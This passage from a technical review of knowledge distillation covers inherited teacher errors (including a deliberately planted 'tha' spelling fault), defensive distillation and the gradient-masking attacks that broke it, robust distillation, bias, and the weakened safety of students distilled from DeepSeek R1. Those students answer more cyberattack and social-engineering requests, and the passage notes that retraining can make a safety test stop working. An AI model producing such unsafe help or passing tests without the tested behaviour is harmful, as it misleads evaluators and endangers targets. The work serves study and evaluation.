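The twin has the teacher's design and initial parameters but learns from the labels alone, with the training data in a different order. It shows how much two networks agree without distillation. The uniform control trains with the distillation loss but uses equal probabilities for every answer instead of the teacher's. This still softens the labels but removes everything specific to the teacher. The distilled students also start from the teacher's initial parameters and train with a weight $\alpha$ of 0.1,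 0.5 or 0.9 on the teacher.

Four measures compare each model with the teacher on test data. Activation distance and Jensen–Shannon divergence measure the gap between the two models' probabilities. Rank disagreement counts how often the two models rank an answer differently by probability, and prediction disagreement counts how often their top answers differ. Mason-Williams and colleagues say that transfer has occurred only if the students are significantly closer to the teacher than both controls on most of these measures.

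The next table gives results, in per cent, for the first teacher in each experiment. Accuracy is the highest across the three values of $\alpha$, and the distilled student's disagreement is measured at $\alpha = 0.9$. On ImageNet the teacher was a ResNet-50, and the student and controls were smaller ResNet-18s. In all other rows, the teacher and student have the same design.

| Data and student | Twin's accuracy | Distilled student's accuracy | Uniform control's accuracy | Twin's disagreement with teacher | Distilled student's disagreement |
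|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers), ResNet-18 | 95.2 | 95.4 | 95.7 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-50 | 60.5 | 60.5 | 60.7 | 15.3 | 15.1 |
| TinyImageNet, augmented, ResNet-50 | 64.0 | 64.4 | 65.7 | 19.6 | 13.6 |
| SpeechCommands (spoken words), VGGish | 87.0 | 88.7 | 89.2 | 14.4 | 11.4 |
| UrbanSound8K (city sounds), VGGish | 79.5 | 79.6 | 80.8 | 19.2 | 18.0 |
| TinyShakespeare (text), Nano-GPT | 57.4 | 58.3 | 57.8 | 24.6 | 18.2 |
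| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 68.0 | 70.3 | 68.4 | 26.4 | 23.5 |

The uniform control was the most accurate in five of the seven rows, although its small lead on plain TinyImageNet reversed with the other two teachers. Real distillation was the most accurate on the text and on ImageNet, the largest image collection in the study, where it led by almost two points. It also led with VGG-19 networks on augmented TinyImageNet, at 63.3% against 62.8%.

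These results do not show that teachers are useless, because the uniform target is a strong baseline. It is equivalent to label smoothing, a well-established way to improve a classifier that adds little computation. The study's own comparison confirms the equivalence, with the two methods reaching 60.7% and 60.8% on TinyImageNet. Too much smoothing lowers accuracy, however. With 200 classes and $\alpha = 0.9$, the target assigns the right answer a probability of only 0.1045, and accuracy on augmented TinyImageNet fell to 40%.

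Students often copied very little from their teacher. On SVHN, distillation lowered disagreement with the teacher from 4.5% to 4.2%, but the best uniform control, which had no teacher, also reached 4.2%. On plain TinyImageNet, the teacher had classified 99.98% of its training images correctly, with an average loss of 0.0014. Its probabilities were therefore almost identical to the labels, so training a student on them was in effect training another twin.

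With augmentation, the teacher got only 84% of its altered training images right, so its probabilities differed more from the labels. Its students' disagreement with it fell to 13.6%, well below the twin's 19.6%.

### More agreement on the teacher's mistakes

Mason-Williams and colleagues examined what the students had copied by splitting the test data into inputs the teacher got right and inputs it got wrong. For each group, they measured how far distillation raised agreement with the teacher above that of the better control. On augmented TinyImageNet, agreement rose by about 12 percentage points on the teacher's mistakes, far more than on its correct answers. Without augmentation, the rise on mistakes was about 0.2 points. For Nano-GPT, agreement rose by up to 10 points on mistakes and just over 2 on correct answers. Agreement rose more on mistakes whenever transfer was clear, including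 when students matched the teacher's internal activations instead of its probabilities.

A teacher's influence on its student is most visible where the teacher is wrong, because a confident teacher that is right adds almost nothing to the label. Suppose the true label is "cat" and the loss gives the teacher's prediction a weight of $\alpha = 0.9$ and the label the remaining 0.1. If the teacher gives "cat" 0.99, the combined target for "cat" is 0.991, almost the same as the label. If the teacher gives "cat" 0.3 and "dog" 0.7, the targets are 0.37 and 0.63, and the student learns to answer "dog".

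Mason-Williams and colleagues showed the effect more directly by planting an error. They trained a Nano-GPT teacher on Shakespeare with every "the" changed to "tha", then distilled it into students that also had the original text as labels. The table shows how many times each model continued "th" with "a" or "e" on unaltered test text.

| Model | "tha" | "the" |
|---|---|---|
| Altered teacher | 454 | 285 |
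| Twin | 106 | 665 |
| Student, α = 0.1 | 106 | 676 |
| Student, α = 0.5 | 199 | 583 |
| Student, α = 0.9 | 436 | 344 |
| Uniform control, α = 0.9 | 127 | 826 |

The controls also produced "tha", presumably because of words such as "that". The correct text prevented any copying of the error when the teacher had a weight of 0.1. At 0.9, the students reproduced nearly the whole error, as they did with two other altered teachers. True labels can therefore protect a student from a known kind of fault, but only if they have enough weight and contradict the fault.

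### Student size and temperature

Larger students copied more. Mason-Williams and colleagues varied the width of a student of Nano-GPT from 10% to 100% of the teacher's. At $\alpha = 0.9$, the rise in agreement on correct answers grew about 2.4-fold over this range, and the rise in agreement on mistakes grew more than fivefold. A smaller student is not necessarily safer, because at 10% to 20% of the teacher's width, the rise on mistakes was already at least as large as the rise on correct answers.

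Raising the temperature reduced the copying of mistakes but reduced useful copying even more. For a student half as wide as the teacher, the largest rises in agreement were:

| Temperature | On correct answers | On mistakes | Best accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.85 | 6.32 | 57.5 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 3.80 | 57.2 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 2.20 | 57.0 |

These figures cover only the top answer. The students' ordering of all 65 possible characters moved closer to the teacher's as the temperature rose, as one would expect, since small probabilities then count for more in the loss. The study's main formula for the loss omits the factor $T^2$, although a later passage mentions it, so higher temperatures may simply have reduced the teacher's influence.

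### How lopsided the copying really is

Distillation has less room to increase a student's agreement with its teacher on correct answers than on mistakes. The Nano-GPT teacher predicted 57.3% of test characters correctly. Its twin was about as accurate and agreed with it on 75.4% of characters, so the twin must already have matched at least 79% of the teacher's correct answers and at most 71% of its mistakes. That left room for distillation to add at most 21 percentage points of agreement on correct answers and at least 29 on mistakes.

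The exact starting points matter a great deal. If the twin matched 90% of the correct answers, it would have matched about 56% of the mistakes. Rises of 2 points for correct answers and 10 points for mistakes would then each close roughly a fifth of the remaining gap, and by that measure the student would show no bias towards mistakes. On augmented TinyImageNet, the same arithmetic gives at least 85% for correct answers and at most 73% for mistakes.

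In the text experiments, a "mistake" is any predicted character other than the one Shakespeare wrote, even though several are often plausible. A student that copies the teacher's guess may therefore be copying a good one. Nano-GPT students at $\alpha = 0.9$ were more accurate than the twin, at 58.1% against 57.4%, but shared more of their mistakes with the teacher.

*How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) found the same combination in particle-physics networks that identify the origin of jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. Distillation brought the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's in all 30 pairs tested and, on average, more than halved the KL divergence. It removed many more mistakes than it added. But in some groups of jets, where a student trained alone did better than the teacher, distillation pulled the student towards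 the teacher's mistakes. Two students of different designs ended up making almost the same predictions in every group.

That last result is a problem for anyone who cares about behaviour. When several models share a mistake, it is harder to catch by comparing them, and a better overall score can hide it. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues on similar grounds that developers should report changes between teacher and student, such as in calibration or refusals, as well as the score the student retained.

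The small size of the language models is another reason for caution. Nano-GPT has six layers and roughly 10 million parameters, and it predicts single characters. Agreement on single characters may be a poor guide to whether two models would give a user the same answer. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) notes that research on fidelity in larger language models has also focused on the next token, and it compares complete responses instead.

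### When departing from the teacher helps

Students differ from their teachers in systematic ways. *On student-teacher deviations in distillation* (Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues, 2023) compared the probabilities that student and teacher gave to the teacher's top answer on each example. In most of the more than 20 combinations of network and dataset, the student exaggerated the teacher's confidence. In image tasks, students were usually even less confident than the teacher when the teacher's confidence was low. In most of the text tasks, students were even more confident than the teacher when its confidence was high.

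Their explanation extends the regression results to gradient descent, the usual method of training by small steps, which learns strong patterns first. In linear regression, the share of a pattern learned by time $t$ is $1-e^{-\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is larger for stronger patterns. A student learns only a share of what the teacher learned, so the share of the original pattern that reaches the student is the product of the two shares.

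Suppose two components have $\lambda = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, and the teacher and student both stop training at $t = 2$. The teacher has learned 0.865 of the strong component and 0.181 of the weak one, while the student has learned 0.748 and 0.033. A teacher stopped when it had learned 0.748 of the strong component would have learned 0.129 of the weak one, about four times as much as the student. Distillation thus strengthens the effect of stopping early, which helps if the weak components are mostly noise.

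To test this on networks, Nagarajan and colleagues gave some CIFAR-100 images wrong labels. The teacher had low confidence on these images, and the student had even less. The student was also about 3% more accurate than the teacher, which had the same architecture, so departing from the teacher removed errors in this case.

The same tendency can do harm. Nagarajan and colleagues trained one teacher that classified every CIFAR-100 training image correctly and another that had fully learned only half of them. Distillation improved the first teacher's student and made the second's worse. Switching to the labels partway through training helped the second student and hurt the first. An 18-layer ResNet classifies only 78% of ImageNet's training images correctly, which may be why self-distillation made it less accurate.

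*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that in self-distillation on small data sets, students that agreed more with their teachers also improved more, although none agreed completely. A student can benefit from following its teacher on most inputs while ignoring some of the noise.

As in regression, a student probably drops scattered errors more easily than consistent ones. The change from "the" to "tha" was completely consistent, so the teacher learned it as a spelling rule, and its students did too.

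## Defensive distillation and resistance to altered inputs

In 2015, three years before born-again networks, Nicolas Papernot and colleagues proposed self-distillation as a security measure in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. They retrained each network on its own softened probabilities. An attack that fooled the original networks around nine times in ten almost always failed against the resulting students. Eight months later, two other researchers showed that such students were nearly as easy to fool as ordinary networks.

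### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model misclassify it. A person still sees a car in the altered photograph, but the network answers "cat". The attacker does not interfere with training, unlike someone who plants a backdoor. For an input $x$ and a chosen wrong answer $t$, the attacker looks for the smallest change $\delta$ that works:

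$$\min_\delta \lVert\delta\rVert \quad\text{such that the network answers } t \text{ on } x+\delta$$

The size of the change can mean the number of altered pixels, the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images, or the largest change to any one pixel. Researchers often limit the largest change to 8/255, or eight steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale. They report robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under attack.

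Most attacks rely on gradients. The attacker keeps the network's parameters fixed and calculates how the output would change with each pixel. A large gradient means that a small change to a pixel has a large effect on the output, so Papernot and colleagues tried to make these gradients smaller.

### Training at a high temperature

Defensive distillation is self-distillation in which both the teacher and the student train at a high temperature. After training, the student runs at a temperature of 1, as usual.

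Papernot and colleagues expected the soft targets to keep the student from overfitting its training images. They also showed that, for fixed logits, raising the temperature makes the output less sensitive to changes in the pixels. They expected the student to keep this lower sensitivity after the temperature returned to 1, but said this needed further analysis.

The researchers tested defensive distillation on nine-layer networks. They attacked each of 100 test images nine times, aiming for a different wrong answer each time, with a gradient-based method that could alter at most 112 input values. The table shows the percentage of these 900 attempts that succeeded.

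| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89 | 87.89 |
| Distillation, temperature 1 | 91.00 | 92.78 |
| Temperature 5 | 24.67 | 67.00 |
| Temperature 20 | 1.34 | 18.23 |
| Temperature 100 | 0.45 | 5.11 |

Accuracy on unaltered images fell by less than 1.4 points at every temperature. At a temperature of 1, as in born-again networks, distillation made little difference to the attack, so the apparent protection came from the temperature, not from retraining itself. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the method also stopped a second existing attack.

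### Why the protection was only apparent

Suppose an ordinary network gives "cat" a logit 5 higher than "dog", which makes the probability of "dog" about 0.007. A network trained at a temperature of 20 divides its logits by 20 before computing probabilities, so training enlarges the logits until the gap is 100, which produces the same probabilities. When the temperature returns to 1, the gap is still 100, and the probability of "dog" drops to about $4\times10^{-44}$.

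With two classes, a gap $g$ and a probability $p$ for "cat", the gradient with respect to the image is

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x} = p(1-p)\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial x}$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.0066 for a gap of 5 and about $4\times10^{-44}$ for a gap of 100. The gap now changes 20 times faster with the pixels, but this does little to offset the much smaller factor. At a temperature of 100, the gradients are usually so small that a computer using 32-bit numbers rounds them to zero, so they no longer show the attacker how to change the pixels.

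The decision boundary between "cat" and "dog" lies where the gap is zero, and multiplying every gap by 20 does not move it. If the ordinary network's gap starts at 5 and an alteration lowers it by 1 per unit of change, the answer flips after 5 units. The distilled network's gap starts at 100 and falls by 20 per unit, so its answer also flips after 5 units.

The original analysis treated the logits as fixed, but training changes them. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that the sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 5.8 in an ordinary MNIST network and 482 in one distilled at a temperature of 100. When they adapted the original type of attack to allow for these larger logits, it succeeded against the distilled network 96.4% of the time and altered an average of 36 pixels. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the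 time and altered 45 pixels. This difference does not show that distillation made the network weaker, because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks.

A second paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), introduced a stronger attack for each of the three measures of size. All three attacks succeeded every time, with or without distillation. The next table gives the average change they needed to produce a randomly chosen wrong answer. Brightness is on a scale from 0 to 1, and the distillation temperature was 100.

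| Measure of change | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pixels | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| Euclidean distance | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Largest change to a pixel | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation had added almost no security. That is slightly harsh for CIFAR-10, where two of the measures nearly doubled. But the largest pixel change, 0.023, is about six brightness steps, still within the usual limit of eight.

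They also varied the temperature from 1 to 100 on MNIST. At higher temperatures the older attack failed more often, as Papernot and colleagues had found, but the new attack's adversarial examples were no further from the original inputs (the correlation between temperature and distance was −0.05). Adversarial examples made for an ordinary network also fooled the distilled one if the ordinary network misclassified them confidently enough, so an attacker did not need the student's gradients. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) acknowledges that attackers can evade the original method and proposes a revised one. It classes defensive distillation as a defence that causes gradient masking, in which the gradients stop being useful to an attacker but the adversarial examples remain.

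The 0.45% success rate correctly measured how often one attack worked, but treating it as a measure of how hard the student was to fool was a mistake. Carlini and Wagner recommend finding out why an attack fails and testing each defence against attacks designed for it. The same applies to tests of other behaviour, because retraining can make a test stop working without changing the behaviour it was supposed to detect.

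### Distilling from a robust teacher

Adversarial training is a more reliable defence. At each step, it searches for the alteration within the limit $\epsilon$ that most increases the network's loss, then trains the network to give the right answer anyway:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon} H\big(y,\,q(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $q(x+\delta)$ for its probabilities on the altered image. This does move the decision boundary away from the training images, but it takes much more computation and usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

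Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, asked whether a student could inherit this resistance by training only on unaltered images. They then tried distillation with altered images included. The table shows robust accuracy in per cent against an attack that takes 20 small steps along the gradient. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that also penalises differences between the network's probabilities for the original and altered images.

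| Data and teacher | Teacher | Student | Unaltered images only | With altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary ResNet-18 | 0.0 | MobileNetV2 | 0.0 | 44.6 |
| CIFAR-10, robust ResNet-18 | 44.5 | ResNet-18 | 40.1 | 51.2 |
| CIFAR-10, robust ResNet-18 | 44.5 | MobileNetV2 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES WideResNet | 56.6 | MobileNetV2 | 21.7 | 50.4 |
| CIFAR-100, robust WideResNet | 28.4 | MobileNetV2 | 1.3 | 27.6 |

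With unaltered images, the robust ResNet-18 passed on most of its resistance, but the more robust WideResNet passed on much less, and almost none transferred on CIFAR-100. Adding true labels with just 1% of the weight reduced the MobileNetV2 student's robust accuracy from 38.2% to 28.4%, and 5% reduced it to 9.7%, while its ordinary accuracy rose from 76.9% to 91.6%. True labels had protected students from a teacher's planted error in the Shakespeare experiment, but here they reduced the resistance that the student inherited. Presumably, training on true labels rewards any feature that predicts the answer, including features that an attacker can easily alter.

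Distillation on clean images can fail to pass on robustness even when the teacher and student have the same design. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) tested models with AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks in which an image counts as correct only if every attack fails. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 8/255, the teacher's robust accuracy was 42.48%. Its student, trained only on unaltered images, scored 0.52%, although its ordinary accuracy was 2.4 points higher than the teacher's. Goldblum and colleagues used a weaker test, so their clean-image students may be less robust than they appear.

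To transfer robustness reliably, the loss has to include altered images. Goldblum and colleagues used

$$L = \alpha T^2 D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^{(T)}(x)\,\|\,q^{(T)}(x+\delta)\big) + (1-\alpha)\,H\big(y,\,q(x)\big)$$

where $\delta$ is the alteration, within the limit, that most increases the student's error. The teacher sees the original image and the student sees the altered one, and the student has to match the teacher anyway. In most of the experiments $\alpha$ was 1, which removes the second term. With altered images, Melis and colleagues' student reached 41.64%, close to its teacher.

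The first term amounts to adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities in place of the labels. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026) therefore describes adversarial training as the source of robustness and distillation as a way of transferring it. The table's first row supports this, since a student trained with a non-robust teacher still reached 44.6%, slightly below the 46.9% that MobileNetV2 reached with adversarial training and no teacher.

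A robust teacher still helps, though the gain varies by student. Distilling the robust ResNet-18 into a student with the same architecture raised robust accuracy from 44.5% to 51.2% and ordinary accuracy from 76.5% to 79.5%, but robust accuracy rose by only one point for MobileNetV2. Goldblum and colleagues tested a MobileNetV2 student with a 1,000-step attack, which found few adversarial examples that the 20-step attack had missed.

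### Stronger teachers, weaker students

Much more robust teachers are now available, but they often produce less robust students. In *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2025) distilled several of them into a ResNet-18 and tested the students with AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, the strongest teacher had a robust accuracy of 73.71%, but its student reached only 44.07%, below the 46.46% that TRADES achieved without a teacher. A teacher with a robust accuracy of 56.94% produced a student at 52.21%.

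The weak students showed robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images but falls on new ones. Their teachers were very confident, even on images altered to fool the student, so the targets they produced were almost the same as hard labels and lost the benefit of softness. Lee and Chung gave more weight to images on which the teacher was less certain, and the student of the strongest teacher improved to 50.34%.

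*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) traces the problem to particular training images. All 60 ResNet-18 networks in the comparison misclassified the same 5,217 of the 50,000 images under attack, even at the point in training when each network was most robust. For a larger WideResNet, the number was 1,559. A large teacher can therefore be confident about an image because of features that a small student cannot learn, and the student memorises accidental details instead. Lee and Chung proved this for a two-layer network that they made unable to detect one of the features.

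They also compared two teachers across five distillation methods. Students averaged 40.68% with the teacher that was confident on the difficult images and 50.59% with the one that was uncertain. Results varied much less between methods. In self-distillation, using a teacher saved at its most robust point reduced overfitting, while using one saved at the end of training made it worse. Yang and colleagues had found that uncertain teachers, which they called tolerant, similarly improved ordinary accuracy.

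### Robust distillation in 2026

Distilled students can now resist altered inputs nearly as well as a well-chosen teacher, but they are still far from secure. In *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) search for two altered versions of each image. One is chosen to fool the student, and the other must leave the teacher at least as confident in the right answer as it was on the original image. The student then learns from the teacher's probabilities on both.

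On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18 student had a robust accuracy of 52.46% under AutoAttack, compared with 54.33% for its much larger teacher. The best ResNet-18 trained without a teacher reached 50.01%, so distillation added about 2.5 points. On CIFAR-100, the student reached 28.49% and the teacher 29.19%. The student's accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images was 82.96%, about 12 points below that of an ordinary ResNet-18. Under attack, it still misclassified nearly half of the CIFAR-10 images.

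AutoAttack is also only a collection of known attacks. A certificate is a stronger guarantee because it proves that no alteration within the limit can change the answer. Melis and colleagues trained students for certification by combining robust distillation with a second loss, which uses interval arithmetic to calculate, layer by layer, how far the outputs could move if every pixel changed by up to the limit. A separate program then tries to certify the answer on each test image.

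With alterations limited to 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the program certified 65.08% of the student's answers as correct and safe from alteration. At 8/255, it certified 35.84%, but the student's ordinary accuracy was only 53.69%, almost 20 points below the teacher's. The teacher had a higher robust accuracy under AutoAttack, at 41.99% compared with the student's 36.69%, but the program could not certify the teacher's answers on any of the first ten images it tried within 1,000 seconds. Because 35.84% of the student's answers were certified, no attack within the 8/255 limit could lower its robust accuracy by more than one point from the AutoAttack figure.

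## Bias, truthfulness and refusals after ordinary distillation

Even when nobody is trying to fool it, a distilled student may make more mistakes about some groups of people, or answer dangerous questions that it would have refused before distillation. Average accuracy, the usual measure of success, can hide these changes.

Suppose 5% of the people in a test set of 10,000 belong to a minority group. A network trained only on the labels correctly classifies 90% of the majority and 80% of the minority, for a total of 8,550 + 400 = 8,950 people. A distilled network of the same design correctly classifies 92% of the majority and 70% of the minority, for a total of 8,740 + 350 = 9,090. Overall accuracy rises from 89.5% to 90.9%, but the error rate for the minority rises from 20% to 30%. Because the majority is 19 times larger, each percentage point it gains can offset a loss of up to 19 points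 for the minority. If both groups counted equally, accuracy would fall from 85% to 81%.

### Rare and difficult classes

In *Teacher's pet*, Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021) found this pattern in self-distillation on ImageNet. A 34-layer ResNet student was 0.4 points more accurate than the same network trained on labels alone, but its accuracy on its ten worst classes was 2.6 points lower. That drop was 0.4 points with 50-layer networks and 3.8 with 18-layer networks. They picked the ten worst classes separately for each model, so the two lists may differ, and some of the difference in accuracy may be chance.

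On CIFAR-100, which has the same number of images in every class, distillation helped the worst classes too. After Lukasik and colleagues removed training images until the most common class had 100 times as many as the rarest, distillation raised average accuracy from 43.2% to 45.4% but lowered accuracy on the ten worst classes from 2.3% to 0.9%. Rarity alone did not cause this drop, because distillation improved the worst class by 4.4 points on a similarly unbalanced version of CIFAR-10.

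They traced the harm to confident mistakes by the teacher. They sorted the classes of the unbalanced CIFAR-100 into ten groups by the teacher's accuracy. In five groups, the teacher gave, on average, more probability to a wrong answer than to the right one. The student was generally less accurate than the teacher on those groups.

Distillation can also raise overall accuracy while lowering it for some groups of people. Lukasik and colleagues distilled random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees, to predict from census data whether someone earned at least $50,000. Overall accuracy rose by 3.1 points, but accuracy fell by 2.4 points for Black women and 5.9 points for Asian men.

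Their remedy was to trust the teacher less on classes it handles badly. The usual loss has one weight $\alpha$ for the teacher, and they gave each class $y$ its own:

$$\alpha_y = \max\Big(0,\ \mathbb{E}_{x\mid y}\Big[p_y(x)-\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{y'\neq y}p_{y'}(x)\Big]\Big)$$

Here $L$ is the number of classes, and the average runs over held-out images of class $y$. With 100 classes, the weight is about 0.6 when the teacher gives the right answer an average probability of 0.6, and about 0.04 when that probability is 0.05. On the unbalanced CIFAR-100, this weighting raised average accuracy to 48.6% and accuracy on the worst ten classes to 4.2%, both higher than without a teacher. On ImageNet it recovered most of the accuracy lost on the worst classes.

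### Gender bias in small text models

In *Why Knowledge Distillation Amplifies Gender Bias and How to Mitigate*, Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2022) looked for the source of bias in DistilBERT, a smaller version of the language model BERT. Their test uses the model's internal representations of simple sentences to measure whether male words and names lie closer than female ones to words about careers, mathematics and science, and further from words about family and the arts. The score is in standard deviations, and zero means no association.

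DistilBERT's normal training combines soft targets, the task of filling in missing words, and a term that aligns the student's internal representations with the teacher's. Without the soft targets, the reported average bias score fell from 0.992 to 0.670 (although the six scores listed for that model average 0.697). One of the six scores fell from 1.428 to 0.139, while two others rose. The model also became slightly worse at general language tasks, scoring 75.2 instead of 76.7.

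Ahn and colleagues also varied the number of layers in the student and found that smaller students were more biased, with a correlation of −0.82 between size and bias. They reduced the normal student's average bias score to 0.738 by blending the male and female versions of words such as "he" and "she" in both the student's input and the teacher's logits during distillation. General language performance stayed at 76.7.

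Bias scores can also improve because a model has become less capable. *DiFair* (2023) tested whether models choose the right gender when the sentence makes it clear and stay neutral when it does not. Distilled BERT models lost more than 25% of their score on sentences that made the gender clear. They seemed less biased on the others, possibly because they gave all gendered words a low probability.

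### Temperature and fairness

Mohammadshahi and Ioannou (2024), in *What's Left After Distillation?*, tested whether the distillation temperature affects fairness, using two standard measures. Let $\hat Y = 1$ mean that the model answers "yes", and let $A$ be the group a person belongs to. The demographic parity difference compares how often the model says "yes" in each group:

$$\mathrm{DPD} = \max_a P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A=a) - \min_a P(\hat Y=1\mid A=a)$$

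The equalized odds difference (EOD) compares a model's errors between groups. It is the larger of two gaps, one in the share of true cases it detects and one in its false alarm rate. If a model detects 90% of smiles on young faces and 85% on older ones, with false alarm rates of 5% and 7%, the EOD is 5 percentage points.

The table gives both measures, in percentage points, for two tasks. In CelebA, a ResNet-18 student distilled from a ResNet-50 predicts whether a celebrity is smiling, and the groups are young and not young. In HateXplain, a DistilBERT student distilled from BERT detects toxic posts, and the groups are the races the posts target. Each figure is an average of five runs.

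| Model | CelebA, EOD | CelebA, DPD | HateXplain, EOD | HateXplain, DPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 4.69 | 9.41 | 1.13 | 1.64 |
| Undistilled student | 6.11 | 10.60 | 6.41 | 3.16 |
| Student, temperature 1 | 6.02 | 9.97 | 6.18 | 3.02 |
| Student, temperature 5 | 5.39 | 9.30 | 3.78 | 1.97 |
| Student, temperature 9 | 5.14 | 9.01 | 2.99 | 1.16 |

Distillation made these students fairer, and more so at higher temperatures. The trend did not hold at temperatures of 20 to 40, where the teacher's probabilities were almost equal. At a temperature of 9, the demographic parity difference was lower than the teacher's. This is not necessarily an improvement, because if young people really do smile more often in the photographs, a perfect model would also have a nonzero difference.

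In all of these comparisons the teacher was fairer than the undistilled student, so a student that copied it more closely would become fairer. Class accuracies on ImageNet fit this explanation. When Mohammadshahi and Ioannou raised the temperature from 2 to 10, the number of classes on which a ResNet-18 student's accuracy differed significantly from its teacher's fell from 314 to 86 out of 1,000, while the number on which it differed significantly from an undistilled student's rose from 77 to 408. At their significance threshold, about 50 classes would differ by chance alone. Copying an unfair teacher more closely could make a student less fair.

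### Students of debiased teachers

Models can also become biased by learning shortcuts from the training data, such as recognising waterbirds by the water behind them. Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025), in *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, trained teachers on two image and two text data sets, using ordinary training and eight methods that discourage such shortcuts. For both teachers and students, they compared accuracy on normal test examples with accuracy on examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

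Students relied on shortcuts more than their teachers did, and larger teachers did not reliably help. In one case, giving the smallest student a larger teacher widened the performance gap between normal and difficult examples from 6.5 to 8.1 points. Students close to their teachers in size kept more of the teachers' resistance to shortcuts.

On text, distilled students' accuracy on the difficult examples was within about one point of undistilled students' accuracy, in either direction. Distillation mainly raised accuracy on normal examples, which widened the gap between the two kinds of example. A small student of a debiased teacher may therefore be more biased than the teacher, but most of that difference would exist without distillation.

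### Refusals in students of reasoning models

DeepSeek trained six Qwen and Llama students of R1 on about 800,000 texts. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares the largest student with R1 and with Llama-3.3-70B, the model that DeepSeek fine-tuned to make that student. The table shows the percentage of each model's responses that GPT-4o judged safe.

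| Type of request | Llama before distillation | R1, the teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches of company policies or government rules | 52.9 | 51.6 | 46.0 |
| Help with cyberattacks | 27.1 | 7.4 | 22.3 |
| Abuse of a tool that runs code | 70.4 | 49.6 | 43.2 |

Distillation made the student less safe on all three tests. On cyberattacks, its safety fell part of the way to its teacher's level. On the other two tests, it ended up less safe than both Llama and R1, so a more faithful copy of R1 would have been safer there. The first row combines subjects with very different results. The student was 11 points safer than Llama on hateful content but more than 20 points less safe on security risks.

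The student's unsafe answers also became more skilful. In a test where the models tried to trick a simulated victim into giving away information, an automated grader scored their skill at social engineering from 0 to 5. Llama scored 1.61, the student 1.96 and R1 2.89. Counting refusals would not show this change, because all three models attempted the attack at least 96% of the time.

Results in Chinese were more mixed. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compared all six students with the Instruct versions of the same Qwen and Llama models, which have been trained as chat assistants. The students refused slightly fewer risky questions on average (59.4% against 60.7%) and gave fewer responsible answers (50.7% against 55.6%), but they also gave fewer harmful answers (3.1% against 5.6%). R1 itself refused 67.6% and gave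 no harmful answers, according to *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025), so the students were again less safe than their teacher.

These averages don't cleanly compare models before and after distillation, because DeepSeek's model list names an Instruct version as the starting point only for the 70-billion-parameter student. The other five began as pretrained models without instruction training. In the one properly matched pair, refusals rose from 52.5% to 55.1% and harmful answers fell from 6.9% to 3.5%. This student, which became less safe in Zhou and colleagues' tests, became safer on these Chinese questions, perhaps because the training texts included a lot of Chinese and Llama had seen little of it.

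### Inheritance, capacity and forgetting

A student can be less safe than the model it started from because it copied its teacher, because it is too small to hold everything, or because the new training overwrote what it had learned. This overwriting, called catastrophic forgetting, happens when fine-tuning changes parameters that an earlier behaviour depended on and the new data don't reinforce that behaviour.

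Inheritance should move a student towards its teacher, as happened with cyberattacks and social engineering. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) offers a hint that students also inherit the way reasoning leads to a refusal. For some prompts, the first sentence of reasoning in the 8-billion-parameter Llama student of R1 largely determined whether it would refuse. The same pattern appeared in a Qwen student of R1, but not in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Inheritance cannot explain, however, why a student would be less safe than both its teacher and its starting model.

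Limited capacity can explain why a small student is more biased than a large teacher, as with DistilBERT, but not by itself why a model becomes less safe after distillation, because the model's size doesn't change. *aiXamine* (2026) also found that the same Llama and Qwen models had markedly different safety profiles after different kinds of distillation. A small model may still forget old skills more easily, because it has fewer parameters to hold both old and new ones.

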